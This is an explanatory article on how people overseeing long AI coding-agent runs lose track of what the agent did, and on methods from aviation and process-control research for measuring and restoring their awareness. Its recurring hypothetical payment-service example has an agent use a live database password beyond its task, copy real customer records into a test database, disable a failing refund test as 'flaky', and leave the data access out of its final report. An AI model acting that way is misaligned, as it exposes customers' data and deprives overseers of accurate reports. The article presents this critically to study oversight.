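# How human overseers lose track of what long-running AI agents have done, and what helps them recover it

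## What does the overseer of a long agent run need to know?

An AI agent is a language model that works toward a goal in many steps, using tools such as a file editor, a command line or a web browser. Unlike a chatbot, which stops after answering a question, an agent can run a command, read the result and continue from there. Agents have so far been used most often for software work, and those that read, write and run software are called coding agents.

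The overseer is the person who has to answer for the result of an agent's run. They can stop the agent, correct it or reject its work, and are often also the user who asked for the work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes why this double role is awkward. The same person wants the task finished and has to judge whether each step is accurate, safe and appropriate. When the agent works for minutes or hours, the overseer can easily end up with a wrong picture of what it did, or with none. People who supervise autopilots and power plants had the same trouble long before language models existed, and the researchers who studied them call the missing understanding "situation awareness".

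### What happens in a run

A run is an agent's continuous work on a task, from the user's instruction to the agent's final response. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses 13.5 million sessions of GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding agent, from the first week of June 2026. It describes a loop in which the model receives the user's instruction, calls a tool, receives the tool's output, and repeats the process until it writes a final response. The user triggers only the first model call of each run, and the agent initiated 87% of all model calls in the data.

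*Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example from Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. A developer pastes in a bug report. The agent searches the code, describes the fault and tries a fix. After another prompt, it adds a test and runs it. The developer then reviews the changes, notices that the agent has altered a function call by mistake, rejects that edit and turns to the other five. The study's sessions lasted about an hour and used a model that is now well out of date, but this sequence of steps is still the usual one.

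Larger runs can involve many failed attempts. In about 9% of the Copilot runs, Liu and colleagues found long chains of failure and retry, typically with 36 model calls, in which a command fails and the agent looks for the cause and tries something else. Long sessions also exceed the amount of text that a model can process at once, so the agent drops or summarises older messages, which is called compaction. Only 7.8% of sessions involved compaction, but they accounted for 44% of all the text that the models processed. If an agent writes its closing summary after compaction, it may be relying on a summary of its earlier work.

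### What the overseer can look at

During the run, the overseer may see approval prompts, which request permission for an action before the agent takes it. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows one before every action by default, and users can turn the prompts off.

The fullest record is the trace, which lists the agent's messages, tool calls and results step by step, but it is very long. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues collected about 4,300 sessions from their own daily work with two coding agents and counted some 430,000 tool calls, or roughly 100 per session. The trace includes each call's arguments and output, along with the agent's reasoning, plans and exchanges with other components. Mitchell and colleagues doubt that anyone can keep up with all this material as fast as agents produce it.

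An overseer can use a trace to answer quite precise questions about a long run, but the trace may be so large that they need another agent to analyse it. *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting* (Blahunka, 2026) describes a night in which coding agents, one of them managing the others, built 11 features of a phone app in 14.6 hours. To find out where the time had gone, Blahunka gave another agent all 34 transcripts and logs, plus the project's version history. Every tool call has a start and an end time, so that agent could assign each second of the night to a category, with an expected error of about 10%. It found that the model had been working for only 26% of the time.

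A diff shows the lines that a change adds to and removes from a set of files. It gives only the net result, so it omits the steps the agent took to get there and anything it did outside those files, such as altering a database. Test results list which automated checks passed, failed or did not run. The final report is the agent's own summary of what it did, and is usually the shortest item. The overseer can also try out the program.

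### Three levels of awareness

Mica Endsley, the human-factors researcher who first defined situation awareness formally in 1988, divides it into three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements of a situation and their state. Comprehension is understanding what those elements together mean for one's goals. Projection is foreseeing what will happen next. A person can succeed at one level and fail at the next. A pilot may read the altimeter correctly (perception) without realising that the aircraft is too low for this stage of the approach (comprehension), or may realise this without foreseeing that it will hit the ridge ahead (projection).

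Endsley also distinguishes situation awareness, which is what the overseer knows, from the activity that produces it, such as opening the trace. The definition must be extended somewhat to fit agents, because a pilot's situation is mostly in the present, while the overseer of a finished run must catch up on hours that have already passed. For an overseer, then, situation awareness is understanding what has happened, what it means and what will happen next.

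Suppose an online shop has a payment service that charges cards and issues refunds. At 2 p.m. a developer tells a coding agent to move the service from its old database to a new one without changing how it behaves, then turns to other work. The agent runs for three hours and makes 340 tool calls.

After 70 minutes, the agent needs realistic data to try out its copying script. It finds a password for the live database in a configuration file, connects, and copies 2,000 real payment records into a test database. About two hours in, one of the service's 412 tests starts to fail occasionally. The test sends the same refund request twice at the same moment and checks that only one refund goes out. The agent tries several repairs, then disables the test with the comment "flaky". At five o'clock, the developer finds a diff covering 61 files and a final report. In the report, the agent writes that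 the move is complete, 411 tests pass, and one unreliable test is off for now, but it doesn't mention the live database.

| Level | What the developer should know | Where to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | The agent changed 61 files, among them the refund code | Diff |
| Perception | The agent connected to the live database and copied 2,000 customer records | Trace only |
| Perception | The agent disabled the duplicate-refund test | Diff, trace, test results, final report |
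| Comprehension | The test failed for a good reason: the old database kept a second request from slipping in between the check for an earlier refund and the writing of the new one, and the new database does not | Trace, for a reader who knows both databases |
| Comprehension | Real customer data now sits where every developer can read it | Trace, together with the company's access rules |
| Projection | After the next release, a customer who clicks twice may get two refunds | No display; the developer has to work it out |
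| Projection | After the next release, the finance team's nightly job, which still reads the old database, will miss every new payment | No display; the developer has to know that the job exists |

The disabled test is the easiest of these facts to perceive, but it is also one of the easiest to misunderstand. A developer who reads "one unreliable test is off" and accepts the agent's explanation has perceived the event but misjudged what it means. The two projections are even harder because they depend on knowledge of customers and colleagues that may not appear anywhere in the run. A better display of the agent's steps would help most with the upper rows of the table.

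The developer does not need to know about all 340 tool calls. Comprehension in Endsley's sense depends on a person's goals, and a variable renamed in forty files hardly matters if the goal is a payment service that pays correctly. Timing also matters, because the developer could have stopped the agent before it copied anything if they had known about the live password at minute 70, but by five o'clock they could only clean up.

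### Neighbouring ideas

Trust is the overseer's willingness to rely on the agent. It is easy to confuse with awareness because both affect how closely people check. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in around 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users stop approving each step and watch for trouble instead.

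That may be right, but usage logs record only what people clicked, so we have to infer what they knew. Anthropic had its model sort a large sample of interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the person supplied missing context or a correction, which suggests they were following the work. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and those people may have noticed only how long it was taking. The developer in the payment example could know nothing about the copied records whether they trusted the agent completely or not at all.

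Code comprehension is how well a person can say what code contains, what it is for and how it would behave if changed. It concerns the code itself, while situation awareness also includes what happened during the run. Someone could understand every line of the new payment code and still not know that the agent had used the live password. The two overlap when a person needs to understand the code to understand an event, as with the refund test.

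Situation awareness here refers to the human overseer's awareness. AI-safety researchers use the similar term "situational awareness" for something different, a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether it is in a test or in real use.

An old objection to the concept of situation awareness is that it can be circular. An investigator says the operator acted wrongly because they lost awareness, then cites the wrong action as proof that they lost it. The objection holds whenever an investigator infers awareness from the outcome alone. It is much weaker if a researcher tests the operator's knowledge directly, for example with a freeze probe, in which the researcher pauses the task, hides the displays and asks factual questions. Researchers also need a measure of awareness that is independent of performance to study the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people respond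 more slowly and perform worse when they must step in after automation has been doing the work.

### How long runs last in 2026

A three-hour run is still unusual. The median Copilot run in June 2026 took 63 seconds, and 90% of runs ended within about six and a half minutes. The mean was slightly higher than that, so a small number of runs must have lasted very long. Whole sessions last longer, and a tenth of them exceeded about three hours. But Liu and colleagues found that in sessions with several runs, the user's own pauses typically made up 80% of the time.

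Anthropic found a similar pattern for Claude Code, where the median run lasted about 45 seconds but a few lasted much longer. The longest 0.1% of runs lasted at least about 25 minutes in autumn 2025 and more than 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became slightly shorter. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which gives undated vendor figures, reports that the top 0.1% lasted over an hour. Such runs are rare but can still be numerous, since the Copilot sample held 95 million runs from a single week.

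People inside the laboratories use agents far more heavily. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had Codex, the company's coding agent, running for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile the figure was about 71 hours a day, which adds together the hours of agents running in parallel. By mid-August, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents in the company's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every workday of human labour. These totals show how much agent work there is to oversee, but not how long a single run lasts.

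Some figures that are often taken for run length actually measure how long a task would take a person. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that more than 70% of Codex users handed over at least one task worth over an hour of human work in May 2026. For October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimate that agents completed 46% of research tasks worth two to four human hours without intervention, and 35% of those worth four to eight. An agent may need far less time than a person. By an outside estimate, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 model could do tasks worth nearly five human hours half of the time. Anthropic contrasts that estimate with practice, where the model's longest one in a thousand runs reached roughly 42 minutes. The human-time figure still matters to the overseer, because half a day's worth of work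 may arrive for checking within the hour.

Some agent runs already last many hours, such as Blahunka's 14.6-hour overnight run, and developers are working on longer ones. In August 2026, OpenAI was testing, but had not released, a mode in which Codex keeps working and sets itself follow-up tasks until someone puts it "to sleep", according to a WIRED report relayed by Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Developing a 'Persistent' AI Agent* (2026). Such a run has no natural end at which the overseer would read a final report and catch up.

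## How can an overseer's awareness be measured?

A researcher could learn little about what the developer knew from the outcome of the payment run. The release might go smoothly because no customer happened to click twice, or fail because of a network fault nobody could have foreseen. To find out what someone has understood, a researcher generally has to ask them, and when and how the researcher asks matters a great deal.

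*Measuring Situation Awareness*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 earlier reviews, lists 38 tools for measuring awareness. Most of the evidence comes from simulator studies of groups such as pilots, drivers, hospital staff and robot operators. Of these groups, robot operators are the most similar to overseers of AI agents.

### Stopping the work to ask

The best-known freeze probe is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), which Endsley introduced in 1988. To prepare it, the researcher breaks each of the operator's goals into the decisions it requires, works out what the operator has to know to make them, and sorts those items into perception, comprehension and projection. Each item then becomes a question.

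In *A Study on Human-Swarm Interaction*, Wattearachchi, Lakshika and colleagues (2025) followed these steps for people who used a tablet to steer 20 simulated robots toward a target. They identified six groups of facts, including where the robots were, which hazards were moving and how many robots had been lost. According to *Situation Awareness Measurement in Remotely Controlled Cars*, a usable question must concern something the operator needs to know and have an answer that is plainly right or wrong. "Do you have a good overview of the robots?" is not usable because its answer is a matter of opinion.

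The researcher freezes the simulation at a moment the operator cannot predict, asks a few questions, and then resumes it. Afterwards, the researcher compares the operator's answers with the simulator's records, or with the answers of experts who know everything that happened, and scores each level of awareness separately.

Critics see it as unfair to hide the displays and make people answer from memory. An air traffic controller has no reason to memorise a call sign that is always on the radar display, and a developer has no reason to memorise the names of 61 changed files. Choosing the questions carefully removes much of the problem. *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) also found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory.

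Reviewers disagree about whether the freeze itself does harm. None of the 11 studies that Endsley examined on this point found that it worsened performance or raised workload, but others point out that nobody can freeze a real operating theatre. Pausing an agent is easier than pausing surgery, but the greater difficulty with agents is that a question can prompt the overseer to look up the answer. A developer who is asked at minute 80 which databases the agent has used will probably check as soon as the screen comes back, which affects any later measurement of their awareness.

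Runs of many hours need less frequent interruptions. *Mission Command in the Age of Network-Enabled Operations* describes a military training exercise in which a SAGAT questionnaire appeared on each staff member's monitor twice a day, and the exercise continued once they had answered. The same routine would suit an overnight agent run. But the researchers had to know the events of the exercise in advance to write their questions, and nobody knows beforehand what an agent will do. One way round this is to record a single run and replay it to every participant.

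### Asking while the work goes on

The Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) leaves the displays on and measures how fast people answer questions. In *Situation Awareness As a Predictor of Performance*, Durso, Hackworth and colleagues (1999) tried it and three other methods on the same 12 air traffic control instructors in 30-minute simulations.

The telephone at the instructor's desk rings, and the instructor picks up when they have a moment. The researcher reads out a question with two possible answers, such as which of two aircraft is lower, or whether two aircraft will get in each other's way. A timer runs until the instructor replies. The instructors took almost 10 seconds to pick up and about 4 more to answer. Most answers were right, as expected with the radar screen in view, so researchers have to use the times to distinguish between people.

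The method assumes that people with good awareness either know the answer or know where to find it. This suits overseers of agents well, because in practice they can always consult the trace. If developers were asked which databases the agent had used, one might answer in seconds, another might remember something odd about a configuration file and find the place within a minute, and a third might scroll through 340 tool calls. Differences that large would be easy to time. However, some overseers would pass the question to another agent, and their response times would mostly reflect how fast that agent reads.

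SPAM lets people put off answering until a quiet moment, so it can make their awareness look better than it is. Response times also tend to rise and fall with workload. Although the screens stay on, the method worsened performance or increased workload in 6 of the 15 studies that Endsley examined.

### Asking people to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) needs no freeze, no timer and no answer key. After the task, people rate ten aspects of the experience from 1 (low) to 7 (high), and the researcher combines the ratings:

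SA = U − (D − S)

D is the demand on attention, the sum of the ratings for how unstable, complex and variable the situation was. S is the supply of attention, the sum of the ratings for alertness, concentration, division of attention and spare mental capacity. U is understanding, the sum of the ratings for the quantity and quality of information and the person's familiarity with the situation. The score is U − (D − S), so it is higher than U when supply exceeds demand. Scores can range from −14 to 46.

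Suppose two developers rate the payment run. One has read only the final report and thinks the afternoon was uneventful. This developer's ratings are D = 6, S = 18 and U = 16, for a score of 16 − (6 − 18) = 28. The other has read the trace, discovered the live database and begun to worry about the refunds. This developer finds the situation complicated and has little spare capacity, so the ratings are D = 16, S = 18 and U = 15, for a score of 15 − (16 − 18) = 17. The developer who knows more gets the lower score. None of the ten ratings depends on whether a developer's beliefs are true, and developers can't adjust their ratings for an event they don't know about.

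The numbers in that example are invented, but research with real operators supports the same conclusion. According to *Measuring Situation Awareness*, Endsley's *The Divergence of Objective and Subjective Situation Awareness* (2020) pooled studies that used both kinds of measure and found no significant correlation between SART and SAGAT overall. Endsley's explanation is that self-ratings reflect people's confidence and workload. This is supported quite directly by a study that used the Quantitative Assessment of Situation Awareness (QUASA), which asks people factual questions and how sure they are of their answers. SART scores correlated positively with confidence and negatively with accuracy.

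However, SAGAT scores did correlate with self-ratings among the 31 people who steered robot swarms for Wattearachchi and colleagues. Perhaps people judge their own awareness better when they can see the robots moving on a map than when the important event is buried in a log. Either way, a developer's statement that they "felt on top of" a long run is evidence about their confidence, which is worth recording because an overconfident overseer stops checking the agent's work.

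### Planting errors

A researcher can also hide an error in the task and see who notices. This is a performance measure, since the researcher infers awareness from what people do. Durso and colleagues did this in two of their simulations, with instructors who had worked in air traffic control for nearly 19 years on average. Accomplices playing pilots repeated instructions wrongly or failed to follow them, and an accomplice acting as the instructor's assistant entered a wrong route into the computer. The instructors noticed 50% of the errors when working alone and 54% with the assistant.

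Finding errors is close to the purpose of having an overseer, and planted errors can also serve as a routine check at work, but they are a coarse measure of awareness. Each simulation had only four usable errors. Instructors who found many errors alone did not tend to find many with an assistant (the correlation was −0.18), so four errors were too few to rank people. A miss is also hard to interpret, because the person may never have looked at the wrong route or may have seen it and thought it harmless. A display designer would want to know which.

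Durso and colleagues also counted the control actions each instructor had left undone at the end of a simulation. Instructors who did well on SAGAT questions about the future had fewer actions left, while those who did well on questions about the present had more. The four who were good only on the present averaged 24 leftover actions, and the two who were good only on the future averaged 8. Groups this small give only a hint, but it is a reason not to add the levels together, because a single total could hide that a developer remembers every edit but hasn't thought about the next day's release.

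Researchers have also tried to measure awareness without asking questions, by tracking people's eyes. Eye tracking shows where someone looked, so at best it measures perception. Even that link is inconsistent, as only four of ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant found a significant correlation between their results.

### How far to trust the comparisons

SAGAT does better than SPAM on most criteria. Endsley mainly compared them on sensitivity, the share of studies in which a measure detected a difference that theory predicted, such as one between experts and novices or between two displays. SAGAT's sensitivity was 85.5% across 152 studies, and 94% across the 64 that had followed the method properly, with real freezes, enough participants and separate scores for levels or questions. SPAM's sensitivity was 64%. Endsley also reported that both methods predict how well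 people perform.

*Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues, 2020) disputes the claim about performance. Endsley's review, which first appeared online in 2019, gave a paper the full score for predictiveness if at least one of its correlations between awareness and performance was statistically significant, even if the others were not. This standard is easy to meet. If the true correlation is 0.29 and a study has 24 participants, the median in this literature, a single test has a 41% chance of reaching significance. A study that reports three correlations has a chance of 1 − (1 − 0.41)³, or about 79%, of finding at least one significant result, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of correlations grows.

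Endsley's average correlation of about 0.46 likewise included only significant and nearly significant results. When Bakdash and colleagues included all 241 correlations reported in 38 of the papers, the average fell to 0.29. Even this may be too high, because 14 papers mentioned a total of 139 non-significant results without giving usable figures. Bakdash and colleagues add that Endsley scored sensitivity by the same at-least-one rule. SAGAT's lead over SPAM may well be real, but "94%" does not mean that SAGAT detects 94% of true differences.

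### Is situation awareness more than a label?

These numbers matter for an older dispute about whether there is anything to measure. In *Human Factors and Folk Models* (2004), Sidney Dekker and Erik Hollnagel argued that situation awareness, like complacency, is a "folk model", an everyday notion presented as a scientific one. They objected that such a term only replaces one label with another, so that "the pilot lost situation awareness" explains no more than "the pilot didn't notice". They also argued that such a term can be applied to almost any accident and that, because of the circularity already described, no observation could count against it.

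Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replied in 2008 that researchers already measure awareness separately from performance, by comparing an operator's beliefs with the true state of the world. An operator may choose badly despite understanding the situation perfectly, or succeed by luck without understanding it at all. They considered the concept falsifiable, since a finding that measured awareness did not help predict how people perform would count against it.

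But the reply makes the concept depend on evidence of prediction, so a review that includes only successful predictions makes the argument circular again. The correction by Bakdash and colleagues therefore matters somewhat here. A modest positive relation remains, and *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a later meta-analysis of 87 studies, also found one.

A correlation of 0.29 means that differences in awareness are associated with about 8% of the variation in performance. Bakdash and colleagues estimate that the true correlation in a new study could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.19 and 0.66. Someone who tests a new display for agent runs therefore has to check whether fewer bad changes get through, as well as whether people's awareness scores rise.

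### A freeze probe for the payment run

For the payment service, a researcher could record the three-hour run and replay it to developers who know the company's systems. At five o'clock, each developer receives the diff, the test results, the final report and the trace, and takes as long as they like. When they say they are ready to accept the change, the researcher blanks the screen and asks six questions, two for each level.

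| Level | Question and options | Answer | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 1. Which databases did the agent connect to? (a) Test databases only (b) A test database and the live one (c) A test database and a backup (d) None | b | The connection command at minute 70 and its output |
| Perception | 2. In what state did the agent leave the duplicate-refund test? (a) Passing (b) Failing (c) Disabled (d) Deleted | c | The agent's edit to the test file; the final test results |
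| Comprehension | 3. Why did that test fail from time to time? (a) Bad timing in the test itself (b) An overloaded server (c) The new database lets both requests pass the check (d) Duplicates in the copied data | c | Failures begin only after the switch; repeat the test on both databases |
| Comprehension | 4. Who can read real payment records now but could not at 2 p.m.? (a) Nobody (b) Database administrators (c) All developers (d) The public | c | The destination of the copy in the trace; the company's access rules |
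| Projection | 5. The change goes live and a customer clicks "refund" twice. What is the worst likely result? (a) A delay (b) An error message (c) No refund (d) Two refunds | d | Send two requests at once to a trial copy of the service |
| Projection | 6. What will the finance team's nightly job find after the release? (a) All payments (b) No new payments (c) Every payment twice (d) New payments only | b | The job's settings; a trial run |

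The developers should see one question at a time, without being able to return to earlier ones, because question 3 reveals that the test had failed. A full experiment would also stop the replay at random moments and ask about events up to that point, because questions asked only at the end tend to be less sensitive.

A researcher can answer the first two questions from the trace, which contains the commands and their output. Question 3 needs more care because the trace also contains the agent's comment that the test was "flaky", and an answer key based on that comment would mark a misled developer as correct. The agent's actions and the tools' output can serve as evidence, but the agent's explanations need to be tested. The trace doesn't help with question 6 because the agent never touched the finance team's job.

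With four options, blind guessing yields one right answer for every three wrong ones. The usual correction therefore takes away a third of a point for each wrong answer:

corrected score = right − wrong ÷ (options − 1)

A developer who has read the final report and skimmed the diff might get questions 2 and 6 right and the rest wrong. Corrected for guessing, the score is 2 − 4/3 = 0.67 out of 6, or 11%, compared with 33% uncorrected. Someone guessing blindly would get at least two right 47% of the time. A developer who has studied the trace and misses only question 6 scores 5 − 1/3 = 4.67, or 78%. Blind guessing produces five or more right answers in about one case in 200. Six questions are too few to grade a single person very precisely, so the method works better for comparing groups, such as 20 developers with one display and 20 with another.

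The correction treats every wrong answer as a guess, but most of the wrong answers in this example aren't guesses. The first developer chose "bad timing in the test itself" because the agent had reported that the test was unreliable. Being misinformed is worse than being uninformed, because developers who know they don't have the answer can open the trace. It therefore makes sense to let people answer "I don't know" without a penalty, and to ask how sure they are of each answer, as QUASA does.

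### Having a model write the questions

Writing such questions takes an expert hours, and the questions fit only one run. In *VibeJam*, Balepur, Chen and colleagues (2026) automated this work for code. VibeJam is a website where study participants build small web applications with a coding agent. When a participant submits the finished work, the platform can pass the code to a language model, which writes questions about that program. Coding experiments have other tests of understanding, such as asking people to recall code or deal with altered versions of it, but researchers usually have to prepare those by hand.

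In the pilot, five computer-science students who had coded with AI before used an agent to recreate simple games such as tic-tac-toe and snake. They worked for 15 to 60 minutes, until they were satisfied. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then wrote 27 questions asking the students to tick the features their website had and the JavaScript functions its code contained. The researchers checked every question and found them all factually accurate.

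The students' mean accuracy was 0.76, where guessing would give 0.50. Rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and perfect knowledge scores 1, that is (0.76 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50) = 0.52. They did far better on features (0.875, or 0.75 rescaled) than on functions (0.625, or 0.25 rescaled). So minutes after finishing their games, they knew fairly well what the games did but not much about the functions inside them.

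The pilot shows that a model can write accurate questions about a program it has just been given, but it provides much weaker evidence about awareness. No comparison group wrote the same games by hand, so the agent may not have caused the gaps, and five students are too few for a stable average. The questions also test only perception. A student could score 100% without being able to explain why the snake sometimes passes through a wall, and it isn't obvious that the maker of a snake game needs to know what its functions are called.

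The students had also been prompting the agent throughout, whereas the payment developer was away for three hours. Because the questions came from the finished code, they could not have covered an event like the copying of the customer records, which did not change the code. A platform could generate questions from the trace instead. VibeJam already logs most of what passes between user and agent, including the prompts, the agent's output and the user's decisions to accept or reject edits. The model writing the questions could still make the mistake the researcher risked with question 3, so someone would have to check its answer key against what the tools returned.

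## Why do people who supervise automation lose track of it?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) points out that engineers who automate a plant automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, even though they often hope to eliminate the operator as the plant's least reliable part. The operator is left mostly to watch the automatic system and take over when something goes wrong. Both are harder for someone who no longer does the automated tasks.

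The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, writing about process industries with some examples from aircraft, wrote that an operator who controls a process by hand builds up a picture of it. This picture consists more of conclusions the operator has drawn from the readings than of the readings themselves, and it takes time to form. Operators of manually controlled plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who suddenly has to take over from an automatic system doesn't have that time, so they act on very little information.

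Skills also fade without practice. An expert operator who has spent months watching may overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth, then struggle to tell whether the fault or their own control is causing the swings. Operators also become worse at recalling what they need to know to diagnose a fault, because people recall most easily what they use often. Bainbridge worried that operators in the early 1980s were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that the next generation would never learn them.

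Bainbridge saw a deeper difficulty in checking automation. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asks the operator to make sure it does the job well. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does so faster, checking its decisions as it makes them is what Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A later review, *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, found that technology had become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies she described remained.

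### Why watching fails

People are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments Norman Mackworth published in 1950, participants watched a pointer move around a dial in equal steps and reported the occasional double step. They missed more of these as time went on. Citing this work, Bainbridge put the limit at about half an hour for a display on which very little happens, even for highly motivated people, though performance declines rather than stops. Plants have alarms because of this decline in vigilance, but someone still has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

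Another problem is automation complacency, which means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. It can affect even someone who is wide awake. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, note that it usually occurs with highly reliable systems, because people easily gain confidence in them. They give the example of a Northwest Airlines MD-80 that took off from Detroit in 1987 with its flaps and slats set wrongly. The crew relied on a warning system to catch that mistake, but it failed, and all but one of the people on board died.

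Checking less is not always complacent. A check is worth making if

p × d × c > t

where p is the chance that there is a serious error, d is the chance that the check finds it, c is the cost of missing it and t is the cost of checking. Suppose it takes a developer an hour to read a trace, the reading reveals half of all serious errors, and a missed error costs 40 hours of repairs. Reading then pays off if more than 5% of runs contain such an error, since 0.05 × 0.5 × 40 = 1. At 2%, a developer who skips the trace is being sensible, and at 10% they are being complacent.

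The developer has to estimate p, however, largely from the errors they have noticed. A developer who never reads traces will count many faulty runs as successes and conclude that checking is unnecessary. Endsley's *From Here to Autonomy* (2017) describes a related "automation conundrum" in which operators become less aware, and less likely to be able to take over when needed, as a system becomes more autonomous and reliable.

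Even an alert and suspicious operator may have nothing to notice. An automatic controller that compensates for a fault also hides its symptoms, so the fault becomes visible only when the controller can no longer compensate. Kaber and Endsley describe a Boeing 747 over the Pacific whose engine was gradually failing. The autopilot compensated, and the crew remained unaware. When the autopilot reached its limit, the jet stalled and fell thousands of feet before the pilots regained control. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should fail obviously.

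### Doing compared with watching

These explanations leave open whether an attentive person with good displays would still lose track. *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (Endsley and Esin Kiris, 1995) tested this. Participants made navigation decisions for a car journey with help from an expert system, a program that applies rules to recommend a choice. The system had five levels of control. From lowest to highest, it left the participant to decide alone; it recommended a choice; it chose, but the participant had to agree; it chose and acted unless the participant objected; and it did everything. Later the system failed, and participants had to make the decisions themselves.

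After the automation failed, people who had been working with it took longer to decide than people who had been deciding for themselves, and those with less awareness of the situation were slower. Participants in the automated conditions could still report the basic facts on the display, so they had evidently been looking at it, but they understood less well what those facts meant for the journey. This loss of comprehension was greatest under full automation, and keeping people involved in the decisions reduced it.

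Endsley and Kiris concluded that people most likely lose track of automation because they shift from active to passive processing. A driver choosing between two routes must compare the figures for each and decide which differences matter, while a driver who is told which route to take can read the same figures without relating them to anything. Bainbridge had raised a similar point about displays, citing memory research in which people remembered information better the more they had worked on its meaning. She wondered how much operators would learn from a display so clear that they didn't have to think.

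A flight experiment fits this explanation. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer found and identified targets, and in one condition the pilot still made the final decision whether to release the weapon. Pilots in that condition responded faster on a separate monitoring task than pilots under full automation. But response speed is only indirect evidence of what they understood.

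### Sharing the work

If doing part of the work preserves understanding, a medium amount of automation might offer most of the benefits with few of the drawbacks. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* calls this a common assumption with mixed evidence. To examine it, Kaber and Endsley split control into four functions: monitoring the situation, generating options, selecting one and implementing it. They defined ten levels of automation by giving each function to the person, the computer or both. In "batch processing", the person generates and selects options, and the computer carries out a queue of orders. In "supervisory control", the computer generates, selects and implements options, while the person helps monitor and can intervene.

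Thirty students played a simulation in which coloured boxes of different sizes moved toward the centre of a screen at different speeds. They earned rewards for eliminating boxes and were penalised for those that reached the centre, and there were always too many to eliminate them all. Each student completed four ten-minute trials. In two, the automation failed three times, at random moments, and the student had to control everything by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the simulation three times to ask SAGAT questions.

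Students recovered from failures better when they had been carrying out the actions themselves, one box at a time, than when they had queued boxes in advance. Kaber and Endsley suggest that students who had queued boxes were concentrating on future boxes and ignoring what was happening at the time, including the failure.

Of the awareness measures, only comprehension differed between levels of automation, as in the navigation study, but this time it was better when the computer made the selection or shared in it. Students understood the state of the game better under full automation than when they did everything by hand. The likely reason is workload, since boxes arrived constantly and students who had to plan and select everything had little time left to take in the situation.

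The two experiments are compatible if active work improves understanding only when it leaves time to think. If so, more human involvement does not always mean more awareness. A developer who approves a hundred commands in quick succession may understand the run less well than someone who watches quietly. Better comprehension also did not guarantee a faster recovery here. Students under "automated decision making", a level with queued boxes, were in the group with better comprehension but also in the group that recovered poorly.

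### Does more automation mean less awareness?

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the idea that a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves results while the automation works but makes them worse when it fails. The effect is named after lumberjacks because taller trees fall harder. The degree of automation rises when a computer does more of a given kind of work, or moves from gathering and analysing information to choosing and carrying out actions.

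In 2014, several of the same researchers had tested this in a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. For each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by outcome, and calculated Kendall's τ, a correlation between rankings. Leaving ties aside, it is

τ = (pairs of conditions in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

so it is 1 if the outcome always rises with automation and −1 if it always falls.

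| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as participants rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

The benefit in routine work is the clearest result, and the effect on awareness is much less certain. Awareness fell with automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two, and the average effect only just passed a one-sided significance test (p = 0.049). One of the two increases came from the box experiment, which *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes in more detail. Some of the awareness measures in the meta-analysis were self-ratings, such as SART, or errors that the researchers attributed to lost awareness, and both are weak evidence of what people knew.

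In the meta-analysis, the shift from automation that analyses information to automation that chooses actions had a correlation of −0.90 with performance after a failure. A plausible explanation is that choosing actions keeps people thinking, and the researchers recommended leaving people some part in decisions and actions wherever recovery matters. The evidence is still very limited, because only two of the six experiments in that comparison measured recovery, with values of −0.82 and −1.

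Most participants in the 18 experiments were students, and only three experiments used experts. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore looked for the trade-off among professional operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, 2020). The operators ran tests of the plant's pressure relief system, either by hand or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. At some point a valve failed to close. Crews with more automation handled the fault no worse and scored higher on a measure of awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

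In an earlier exchange about levels of automation, Jamieson and Skraaning argued more broadly that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so results from simple laboratory tasks are a poor basis for predicting what people will do in a control room.

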